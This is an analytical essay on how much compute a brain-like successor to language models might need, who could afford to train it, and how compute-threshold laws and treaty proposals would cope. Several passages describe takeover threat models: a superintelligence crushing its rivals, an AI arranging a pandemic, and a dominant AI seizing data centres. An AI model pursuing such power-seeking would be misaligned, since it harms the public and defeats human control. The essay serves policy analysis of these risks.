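| Training compute (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from | H100-days | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Rental cost | Who could pay |
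|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²² | Byrnes | 690 | 8 | $46,000 | A hobbyist with savings, nearly any university group |
| 3 × 10²³ | A human lifetime, in Greenblatt's example | 10,400 | 120 | $690,000 | A well-funded university group, a young start-up |
| 10²⁴ | The June 2026 essay's minimum | 35,000 | 390 | $2.3 million | A start-up with investors, a mid-sized company |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 690,000 | 7,700 | $46 million | A well-funded AI company, a large corporation, most states |
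| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 17 million | 190,000 | $1.1 billion | A few firms, a few rich states |

A hobbyist would probably pay the advertised price, for which EconoTimes reports a median of $3.53. At that price, the smallest run would cost $59,000, about as much as an expensive car.

A comment under *Foom & Doom 1* gives a lower price for a human lifetime of computation, putting 3 × 10²³ FLOP at roughly $200,000 now and about $30,000 in five years. At the reference price, $200,000 rents 73,000 H100-hours, which is slightly too few to finish in 16-bit arithmetic even at the chip's peak speed. The $200,000 figure is possible with 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast. If an H100 rented for $2 an hour, an 8-bit run would need a utilisation of a little over 40% to stay within $200,000.

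The forecast of $30,000 looks optimistic. It requires the price of computation to fall by almost a third every year, whereas Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective a year, which is a price fall of about 23%. At that rate, $200,000 would fall to $54,000 in five years, and $690,000 to $185,000. But rental prices rose in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that an H100 cost 35% more to rent than in January, and that even six-year-old A100s had become more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the shortage to demand for Anthropic's coding tools, the spread of open models, and newly funded laboratories that want their own chips.

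The difference between $200,000 and $690,000 hardly changes who could afford such a run, because a start-up could raise either amount. The commenter argued that researchers can now afford many experiments that use about as much compute as a human lifetime, which they couldn't before, so a new method might turn up even if language models stall. The commenter still put the chance of human-level AI within ten years at only about 20% in that case.

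### Who owns and uses the chips

Byrnes expects that once the new method is known and developed, the actors able to train a superintelligence from scratch will "probably number in the tens of thousands", spread around the world. He says people who focus on language models tend to imagine five giant firms instead.

There are easily enough chips for that many actors if he is right about the compute. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If 30,000 groups each rented eight H100s for the same three months, they would use 1.2% of that stock. At 3 × 10²³ FLOP per run they would need 17% of it, and at 10²⁴ they would need 58%, so in practice they could not all train at once, though they could take turns.

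A few companies own most of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But owners rent out much of their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware, and about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as Google's own products.

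Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates how much compute the five best-equipped American developers used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
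| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million chips. Their share of the world's compute depends on how many of the chips sold were already running. If data centres take three months to install a chip, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If installation takes six months, about 12 million were running and the share was 51%. Epoch AI itself concluded in May 2026 that the five probably used less than half.

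Their share has probably grown since then. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that the computing power of newly sold chips is growing about 2.5-fold. In an illustration from May, two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Within five years they have about 80%.

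Even such concentration would hardly affect Byrnes's estimate. The remaining fifth of today's stock would be 4 million H100s, and his 30,000 groups need 240,000 in total. Refusing to rent to suspicious customers would also be difficult, since the October sample of advertised prices covered 34 separate providers. Concentration matters much more if the run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each of the five developers in the table could have finished such a run in 90 days with the chips it had at the end of 2025. OpenAI would have needed about 11% of its chips and SpaceXAI about 31%.

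These statistics cover data-centre chips, so they also leave out gaming cards, which could do a small run. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes noted that Nvidia had apparently sold 130,000 RTX 4090s by January 2023, mostly to people with gaming PCs. About 47 of these cards could do 2 × 10²² FLOP in 90 days if the method tolerated slow connections between them, and would have cost $75,000 at the launch price.

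Export controls don't reliably keep chips out of a country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, enough to give 12,000 groups eight each.

Memory requirements could reduce the number of actors able to train such a system, even if the method needs few operations. Storing one byte for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses would take about 1,250 H100s. If they could all work at the usual utilisation, they would finish 2 × 10²² FLOP in about 13 hours, and the run would still cost about $46,000. But a system that must process years of experience in order can't be sped up that much. If training took ten weeks, renting 1,250 H100s would cost about $5.8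 million, which would rule out hobbyists and most university groups.

### Who has trained at each level

Far fewer developers have done large training runs than could afford them. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models, from 12 developers, as trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Eight of the 12 developers had reached 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and only xAI and probably Anthropic had passed 10²⁶. The list includes the Saudi oil company Aramco and the French start-up Mistral, so runs above 10²⁵ FLOP were not limited to American companies or technology giants.

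At lower levels of training compute, we have counts of models but not of developers. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025. If their developers averaged 2.75 models each, like those on the shorter list, there were about 120 developers. Both counts are a year and a half old, and the true numbers are certainly higher now.

Byrnes's "tens of thousands" is therefore at least a hundred times the number of developers known to have trained anything above 10²³ FLOP. Both numbers can be right, because until now there has been little reason to spend $690,000 on a training run when a new language model of that size would have been worse than ones available for free. If the same money bought a human-level system, many more people would raise it.

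At 2 × 10²² FLOP, a cautious estimate is that tens of thousands of actors could pay, and the real limit would be skill. That estimate could still hold at 10²⁴ FLOP if ordinary companies count, since $2.3 million is a modest project for a mid-sized firm. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a few hundred seems more plausible, because the buyer needs $46 million and a team that can keep nearly 8,000 chips working together. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the number is probably between 5 and 20, including the largest Chinese developers and a few governments. These are judgements based on the prices, as nobody has surveyed who would be willing and able to train such a system.

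### The cost of finding the method

The rental costs above leave out the failed runs that an inventor also has to pay for. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments, and it sees the same pattern at other laboratories.

If an inventor needs the equivalent of 100 full-size runs to find a recipe that works, the research costs $4.6 million at Byrnes's figure, which a start-up can raise. At 3 × 10²³ FLOP per run, it costs $69 million. At 2 × 10²⁵, it costs $4.6 billion, so only a handful of companies could do the research, although hundreds could repeat the result. The true number of trials could be far from 100, and many of them could be smaller than the final run.

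Skilled people would cost more than chips if the training run is small. Byrnes allows up to 30 person-years of work between the first impressive result and superintelligence. At $300,000 per person-year, that work would cost up to $9 million, about 200 times the price of his training run. He also thinks most of the difficulty comes before that stage, while the method still looks irrelevant. But he points out that developers of the next method won't have to wait for huge data centres or a large pool of experts in machine learning and parallel computing, because developers of language models have already built up both.

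Large companies have an enormous advantage if the search needs computation. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so it had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of the year. With those, it could do about 1,250 runs the size of Byrnes's every day, while a university group with ten H100s would need ten weeks for one.

Byrnes answers that people collectively do far more tinkering on small clusters than on giant ones. If a new kind of algorithm improves much faster with scale than today's do, a start-up or university group could find it. They might then take it to human level with the chips they already had, because to get funding for a giant run they would first have to make the method understandable to investors and able to run on thousands of chips at once. This is plausible if finding the algorithm depends on an unusual idea.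 But a big company can run more trials when each one needs less compute, so a low compute requirement doesn't by itself give the small group an advantage.

A commenter who disagrees with Byrnes gave about a 3% chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100s would build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. The estimate assumes that governments or agreements aren't holding the larger groups back. A cluster of 32 H100s costs about $2,100 a day and could do 8 × 10²² FLOP in 90 days, four times what Byrnes thinks is necessary. So the commenter must doubt the method, the speed or the order of events.

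The same commenter thought a sudden advance by anyone was more likely, giving 10% to a jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress, or perhaps 400 times more effective compute, before AI can fully automate AI research. They also counted the huge investment of recent years as mild evidence against the small-group scenario, by a factor of about two, because people who expected gradual progress had predicted it and Yudkowsky's side hadn't. They said their 3% estimate wasn't stable and that they would raise it slightly out of respect for those who disagree.

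### Who is looking

The best-known companies seeking other methods have far more money than Byrnes's researchers with toy models. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024 and said in November 2025 that it had raised $3 billion. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in early 2026. He has argued for years that predicting text won't lead to human-level AI, and he wants systems that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, raised about $1 billion in 2026 for his new company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build systems that learn from their own experience without human data. Its approach is the closest of the three to next-paradigm AI as defined here.

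At the reference price, $1 billion would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP if none of it went to salaries. AMI Labs or Ineffable Intelligence could therefore afford several training runs the size of GPT-4's, along with the experiments before them, but not one the size of Grok 4's. They could afford thousands of runs of the size Byrnes estimates.

Sutskever has said the most about compute. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that SSI has more compute for research than its budget suggests, because larger companies use much of theirs to serve users and develop products. He also noted that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, was trained on two graphics cards, and that the original transformer experiments used no more than 64. He thinks research needs some compute, but not obviously the largest amount anyone has. This supports Byrnes's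 view that people can find a method with little compute, but it is weak evidence about the final training run, since the transformer became really useful only after companies had trained it on thousands of chips. LeCun and Silver have said more about data than about how many operations their methods would take, so the best clue to what they expect is how much they have raised. Raising $1 billion suggests that a founder expects to need more than ten H100s, though salaries and failed experiments could use up a lot of the money.

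Some efforts are much smaller. The games programmer John Carmack raised $20 million in 2022 for Keen Technologies, which works on reinforcement learning. That sum would pay for about 440 runs of 2 × 10²² FLOP. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of the neuroscience company Numenta, has a few million dollars and is trying to build a learning system based on how the cortex works. It publishes its code.

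Byrnes is uneasy about all work to replace language models with something more powerful. He says almost everyone he can think of who is attempting it describes it in terms that sound like safety, such as robustness, adaptability or controllability. He believes they are mostly sincere but mistaken.

### Secret, published or leaked

The number of capable actors also depends on who knows the method. If one group discovers it and keeps it secret, only that group can train the system, however little training costs. Outsiders might not notice the discovery. Byrnes expects the inventors to release no product before they reach superintelligence, because they would need little money for chips and their engineers' time would be better spent improving the system than selling it.

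Current AI companies keep many of their methods secret, which gives them a lead of months. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) matched what closed models had achieved in cybersecurity six to seven months earlier. A new method might stay secret for longer, because rivals of today's companies have the advantage of being able to study released products and knowing roughly what they are trying to copy. But departing employees can easily take a fairly simple idea with them. Sutskever told Patel that he had opinions on why people generalise so much better than models do, but that this was one of the ideas researchers no longer discuss freely. Any colleague who knows his opinions could take them to another employer.

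Byrnes thinks a group with excellent secrecy and a long lead could use that lead to test its system carefully, which would slow things down by months at best. He doesn't expect any group to do so.

If the inventors publish their method, the number of actors who could train such a system will rise towards the numbers in the first table, but with a delay. For example, DeepMind published its Go program AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, and Facebook released a replication a little over six months later. Volunteers who pooled their home graphics cards also built a superhuman program, Leela Zero, from the same paper. DeepMind's run had used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so volunteers can eventually reproduce a published method that needs about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime.

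Publication would also raise the cost of renting chips. Once people knew that a rented chip could do an expert's work, they would bid up the rent until it reflected the value of that work. In 2026, the rent of an H200, the H100's successor, rose 160% because of systems far less capable than that. At $50 an hour, Byrnes's run would cost $830,000 and a lifetime of computation $12.5 million. Many of the tens of thousands of actors could no longer afford it, unless they already owned chips or had started early. The rental costs in the table therefore apply only to those who start soon after publication.

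Nobody can take back a published method. Byrnes finds it hard to imagine governments treating papers about toy models as they treat nuclear secrets. He recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway and the restrictions were found unconstitutional. He doesn't think forcing everyone to publish would help either, because a small group with a few chips could ignore the rule and wider knowledge would make the final advance even faster.

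The weights of a finished system could also leak while the training method stays secret. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers the case where, contrary to Byrnes's own view, only a few closely monitored actors can afford training. Even then, he expects the trained weights to end up on the dark web eventually. Anyone who downloaded them could fine-tune the system, or train it a little further, for their own purposes. He thinks this carries similar risks to training a system from scratch and takes far less compute, so the cost of training may not matter much in practice.

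The argument is stronger for a brain-like system than for a language model. Byrnes expects such a system to keep learning as it works, so anyone who can run a leaked copy could also teach it new skills. In 2023, the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked onto a public forum within about a week of being shared only with approved researchers. But Meta had given them to many people, and a company that guarded its weights closely could prevent a leak for much longer.

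The effect of a leak depends on how much the system costs to run. If one H100 is enough for human-level work at human speed, as Byrnes's figures imply, running the system for a year costs $24,000, and millions of people could afford to run a leaked copy. If the Metaculus median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is right, a single copy needs about 900 H100s and costs $22 million a year, so few thieves could do much with it. Leaks therefore make the cost of training less important only if the system is cheap to run, which is a separate question from how much compute training takes.

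### Whether larger actors would stay ahead

The number of actors that can train a human-level system may be the wrong measure if the largest companies always have much better ones. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown make this argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), which describes two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that more actors can train a system of a given ability, and the performance effect is that every actor can train a better system with the resources it already has. Large investors in compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and can stay ahead even as older capabilities spread.

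Suppose a new method gets 1,000 times more from each operation. A group with 2 × 10²² FLOP could then train what used to take 2 × 10²⁵, but a company with 3 × 10²⁷ could train what would have taken 3 × 10³⁰, and would still have 150,000 times as much compute as the group. The commenter who gave the 3% estimate thinks each tenfold increase in effective compute currently improves a language model by about one standard deviation of human ability, and can imagine a new method improving by four to six standard deviations per tenfold increase. At those rates, the company's system would be at least 5 standard deviations ahead of the group's, and perhaps more than 20. The company could also run far more copies of its system. At one chip per copy, OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 could have run 1.7 million copies.

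The companies could use their stronger systems to protect everyone else, by finding software flaws before attackers do or by developing vaccines. But they would have this lead only if they also had the new method. While a small group kept the method secret, a million chips running language models might not match the group's system, and the performance effect would start only when the method spread.

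Byrnes accepts that bigger systems will be more capable, but he argues that a system's danger depends mainly on its absolute capability. A system that can do original science as well as John von Neumann could probably arrange the manufacture and release of a new pandemic, and a better system elsewhere wouldn't make it less able to do so. He doubts that the owners of the better systems would prevent it. They might not try, they might fail to coordinate, or attack might be easier than defence. He compares this to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous and has not been banned despite the many clever people and powerful institutions in the world.

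The answer is convincing for pandemics, where one success is enough and a vaccine takes time to reach people. It is weaker for threats that a defender can remove in advance, such as software flaws. Early evidence on cyberattacks is mildly reassuring. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking skills. But three months is a short time, and Anthropic had built in safeguards that someone training their own system could omit.

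Byrnes also expects the first superintelligence to be able to crush or buy out all its competitors if it chooses. If so, most of the tens of thousands of actors who could train one might never get to do so. Their number would still matter, because any of them could be first, and delaying superintelligence would require all of them to hold back.

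## What cheap training would mean for rules based on compute

Governments that want to restrain AI developers, or at least have them report what they are doing, have mostly written rules for large training runs. These rules set a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a developer has legal duties or faces restrictions.

Nobody can test how dangerous a system is before it exists, but a developer can calculate a training run's compute in advance from the number of chips and the length of the run. Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, the officials who will review its definitions every year are to favour ones that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute suits these aims when runs are large, because a large run needs a building full of chips that somebody had to sell, house and power. A high threshold also spares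 small developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) records that legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The law's duties begin at 10²⁶ FLOP, which costs about $230 million at the reference price.

The compute for a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP, the amount Byrnes thinks would be enough, is just as easy to calculate in advance. But the run costs $46,000 and takes eight chips about three months, so outsiders would have almost nothing to notice.

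### Thresholds in December 2026

The EU has the lowest compute thresholds in force. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows that the amendments of July 2026 did not change this figure. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce its systemic risks, which the Commission says include loss of control over the model.

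A lower tier starts at 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model above this threshold normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer has lighter duties, such as having a policy for complying with copyright law. Officials first proposed 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison in *EU Commission* (2025). Byrnes's run would exceed the draft threshold but fall below the final one.

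California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Under California's law, in force since January 2026, developers above the threshold must publish basic facts about a model when releasing it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Every three months, they normally send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models.

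New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It imposes most of the same duties as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that adds yearly independent audits of large developers, Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports.

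The table applies these rules to Byrnes's figure, to the computation of a human lifetime in Greenblatt's example, and to the inefficient first system Greenblatt imagines.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | 2 × 10²² | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ | Not normally | Yes | Yes |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Only if the Commission designates it | Only if the Commission designates it | Yes |
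| California | 10²⁶ | No | No | Yes |
| New York, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | No | No | Yes |
| Illinois | 10²⁶ | No | No | Yes |

The smallest run would use one five-thousandth of the compute at which the American laws apply. Europe has more room to act because the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold. A model below 10²³ FLOP can also count as general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. But these duties apply to companies that place a model on the European market, and Byrnes expects the inventors to reach superintelligence before they release anything.

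Testing what a system can do, instead of counting operations, could also miss abilities the system gains later. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to keep learning, so it might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later.

Even a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP could escape the stricter American duties. A start-up could pay the cost, about $690 million, with its investors' money. If the start-up and its affiliates had less than $500 million in revenue the year before, California would not require it to publish a safety plan or report on internal use. California's law also covers only models trained on "a broad data set", and a court might have to decide whether that describes a system that learned mainly from its own experience in a virtual world.

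The law anticipates part of the problem. The legislature found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that new legislation might then be needed. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and writes that how well it works will depend partly on which companies it covers. This approach suits a danger that grows slowly enough for lawmakers to gather evidence first, but Byrnes expects at most two years between the first impressive result and superintelligence, and possibly much less.

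The yearly review may also raise California's threshold, which would be the wrong direction if capable models need less compute to train. Officials must recommend definitions that keep the law aimed at models "at the frontier", so if the largest runs keep growing, they would naturally recommend a higher threshold. The European rule is better designed for this situation, because it requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect better algorithms as well as better hardware.

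Congress may replace the state laws. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Its main federal duties would apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so they wouldn't cover a small group either.

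### Proposals for much lower limits

MIRI researchers published a draft treaty in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also prohibit some research into better algorithms. The researchers concede that such a ban is "controversial and normally a bad idea", as Forethought reports, but consider it necessary to prevent superintelligence.

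Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, suggest an even lower limit on hardware in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Under their proposal, nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also make it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI methods.

On paper, the treaty covers all three runs, since it would ban the one of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and require monitoring for the other two. But inspectors can't see a run that nobody declares, so in practice a great deal depends on what people could do with the chips they may keep unmonitored. At one-third utilisation, the runs would take:

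| Unmonitored H100s | 2 × 10²² FLOP | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 weeks | 3.6 years | 3,600 years |
| 16 | 6 weeks | 1.8 years | 1,800 years |

Both limits would therefore stop the giant run and slow the middle one to a pace few people would accept, but neither would stop Byrnes's run. Several groups could also pool their permitted chips over the internet if the method worked over slow connections.

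*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, an essay on an AI safety forum, proposes setting the legal limit at least 1,000 times below the level believed to be dangerous, because people can join many small computers together. Its writer considers a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, almost certainly safe. The writer considers a Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer, probably safe, partly because programmers have had that much power on their desks since the late 1990s without producing human-level AI. The writer thinks IBM's Watson, a 2011 machine with about the arithmetic speed of one RTX 4090, is probably dangerous.

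If one gaming card is enough, the thousandfold margin puts the limit at about 10¹¹ FLOP/s, well below the speed of an ordinary laptop. Factories would have to stop making powerful chips, and governments would have to collect the ones people already own. The writer admits that an immediate ban would cause chaos and that even a gradual one might create a black market. Few governments would attempt this based on an unproven estimate.

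Lower thresholds also cover many more harmless projects. In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted about ten times as many models above 10²³ FLOP as above 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²² FLOP would apply to runs costing $23,000, so inspectors would spend most of their time on ordinary academic and commercial work.

### Byrnes on regulation and campaigning

Byrnes thinks knowing where the giant data centres are and what code they run probably helps governments, but only marginally. He expects the crucial discovery to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and post their papers and code online. He calls ten H100s "all-but-impossible to track or govern". He thinks a few measures would help slightly, such as governments announcing that AI companies may cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law, and that some form of liability might be useful.

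Byrnes also worries that public campaigns to delay AI could help researchers who are trying to replace language models with something more powerful. Most campaigns are about language models, so these researchers can tell campaigners that they dislike language models too, and present their own work as the answer. He expects them to convince colleagues and regulators, because they already believe it themselves.

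Byrnes imagines campaigners replying that people warned about AI in general for decades, going back to Alan Turing, and almost nobody listened. They would say the public began to pay attention only when the warnings were about systems it could see. Byrnes has no answer to this. He still favours education about the risks of other kinds of AI, mainly because it encourages safety research. He expects it to delay dangerous systems only slightly.

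His examples show that researchers describe this kind of work in the language of safety, but not that a campaign has brought anyone funding or a favourable law, so the size of the effect is unknown. Compute rules could help the same researchers more directly. A strict limit on large runs would make a method that needs little compute more valuable, and some of the researchers now working on language models would look for one. The limit could speed up the discovery of such a method if one exists, and would keep working if none does.

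### If training turns out to be expensive

The June 2026 essay on sample efficiency concludes that better algorithms are unlikely to make compute rules irrelevant, because most known ways of learning from less data use more compute. But the essay's minimum of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of Europe's systemic-risk threshold and a hundredth of the American one. If the true requirement is near that minimum, compute rules could work only if governments lowered their thresholds.

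The essayist is much less sure about rules on running systems. A finished system can be far smaller than it was during training, so it might fit on a gaming card even if training it took a data centre. The essayist thinks such a copy probably couldn't make itself much more capable on the same card, since continued learning would still take a lot of compute. Rules on training would then limit who could create new systems but do little about leaked copies.

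Greenblatt's forecast gives compute rules force for a limited time. Suppose that the first human-level system takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that better algorithms then reduce the requirement every year. The draft treaty assumes a threefold fall each year, while Ho's best guess for all training is tenfold. The time until a human-level run no longer crosses each threshold would be:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Fall needed | At threefold a year | At tenfold a year |
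|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ (American states) | 3-fold | 1 year | 6 months |
| 10²⁵ (EU, systemic risk) | 30-fold | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 10²⁴ (draft treaty's ban) | 300-fold | 5.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 10²³ (EU, general-purpose) | 3,000-fold | 7.3 years | 3.5 years |

The early part of this period could matter most. If the first system automates much of AI research, as Greenblatt expects, what its owner does in the first year may decide who builds superintelligence and how carefully. Existing laws would apply to that owner if it were one of today's large developers, but they would not stop the training run, because they mostly require plans, reports and risk reduction. Officials would learn that something important was happening but would need other powers to act on it.

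Automated research could also shorten every period in the table. The owner of the first system would be best placed to reduce the compute the method needs. If the improved method then leaked, others could train a human-level system below the thresholds without years of progress of their own.

### Limits on research and limits on chips

Compute thresholds become less effective as algorithms improve, so governments might try to slow algorithmic progress. Forethought argues that this may fail unless they also limit compute, because improvements that help mainly at large scale become easier to find as training runs grow. For example, a plan called *AI 2040* would hold algorithms back while letting training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Forethought's argument implies that researchers would keep coming across the improvements that the plan is meant to prevent.

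The same argument makes a limit on the size of runs look more effective. Forethought uses Gundlach and colleagues' results to compare progress between 2017 and 2025 with and without growth in compute. As runs grew, training became 21,400 times more efficient. Had runs stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have become only 155 times more efficient, and the compute needed would have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7. At the slower rate, the compute needed to train a system that initially takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would fall below the draft treaty's limit after about nine years, compared with five at the rate the treaty assumes. Forethought concludes that there is less need to ban research if a strict limit on runs is in place.

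But almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer. A limit on runs seems to slow gradual improvement much more than it slows a single new design whose advantage is visible in small experiments. Next-paradigm AI would also be a new design. A limit could keep it hidden for many years if its advantage appears only in large runs, but would do almost nothing to prevent its discovery if a toy model is enough to reveal that advantage, as Byrnes expects.

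Preventing that discovery would require restricting research itself. Officials would have to recognise the important idea among thousands of papers on toy models, before its value was clear to most experts, and do so in every country with capable researchers. Byrnes doesn't expect governments to try. Current law tends to protect research instead. The New York State Senate's text exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. The exemption hardly matters while the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, but at a much lower threshold it would protect some of the people Byrnes is most worried about.

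An older argument about spare hardware gives a separate reason to limit chips. In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Anders Sandberg considered what happens if computers become powerful enough for human-level AI long before anyone works out how to program it. Whoever finds the program can then run a huge number of copies at once, or a few very fast. If hardware is the limiting factor instead, the first systems are few and slow, and society has more time to adjust.

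The size of the effect depends on how much compute each copy needs. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could run about 20 million copies of a human-level system if each needs one H100, but only 22,000 if each needs 900, as the Metaculus median implies.

Byrnes expects there to be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of the AI when the method arrives. He thinks that many copies could soon run the power grid and the chip factories themselves, which weakens the reassuring argument that an AI would have to keep people alive to do that work. Spare chips also matter if the first version is inefficient. In the comments under Byrnes's essay, Greenblatt notes that developers could scale up a new method quickly if the data centres built for language models still existed.

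People sometimes use the spare-hardware argument against any pause in training. They say that if a law forbids large runs while factories keep making chips, even more spare chips will be available by the time of a later discovery. However, a ban would also reduce the demand that pays for new factories. And most chips wouldn't be idle, because customers would be using them to run existing models, so a newcomer would have to outbid those customers or break into the machines. The argument is therefore a good reason to limit chip production as well as the size of runs. It is a much weaker reason to hurry, because a delay also gives safety researchers more time.

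### A vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his examples, anyone can make a nuclear weapon at home from simple materials. Laws and most people's good intentions wouldn't be enough, because a few people among billions would still use one. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the urn contains no black ball.

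If training were cheap, many groups could do it, and a small risk from each would add up to a large one. Suppose that each group able to train a human-level system has a 0.01% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. With ten such groups acting independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 0.1%. With 30,000 groups, it is 95%. The 0.01% figure is invented, and a catastrophe that ended the race would rule out any later ones, but the comparison shows why safety rules that work for a few companies could fail for tens of thousands of actors.

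AI could be worse than Bostrom's home-made bomb in one way, because the bomb needs somebody who wants to cause destruction, while a well-meaning group could lose control of an AI system by mistake. Reducing the number of malicious people, which is one of Bostrom's possible remedies, would therefore leave much of the danger in place. The others he considers are restricting the technology, policing people closely enough to stop almost any dangerous act in time, and establishing effective global governance. He recognises that the surveillance needed for such policing could enable tyranny.

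Byrnes points out that the alternative to many powerful AIs may be a single dominant one, which he calls a terrifying single point of failure. That AI might secure every data centre in the world and then delete itself or hand its power to a trusted institution, but until then everyone would depend on its behaviour. Byrnes takes no position on which of the two situations is more dangerous, and he doesn't endorse world government or mass surveillance as the answer.

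### Secrecy, defences and early safety research

A group that kept the method secret could use its lead for careful testing only if it was well ahead, knew that it was, kept its staff from talking, and chose caution over the advantage of moving first. Byrnes argues that if the method gets out, progress becomes too fast for anyone to use the new systems for safety work, and that if it stays secret, outsiders can't evaluate the risks, join the safety research or prepare the rest of society. A group could reduce the second problem by sharing the method with a few trusted evaluators, though each additional person makes a leak more likely.

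Defences built in advance don't depend on finding the inventors. Governments and companies could repair software, secure data centres and prepare to make vaccines quickly, and much of this would be worthwhile even if next-paradigm AI never arrived. Paul Christiano has suggested that safe AI systems could go further by using up "free energy", the unexploited opportunities that a dangerous AI would need to gain power, such as unsecured chips, profitable businesses that nobody has started and people unprotected against manipulation.

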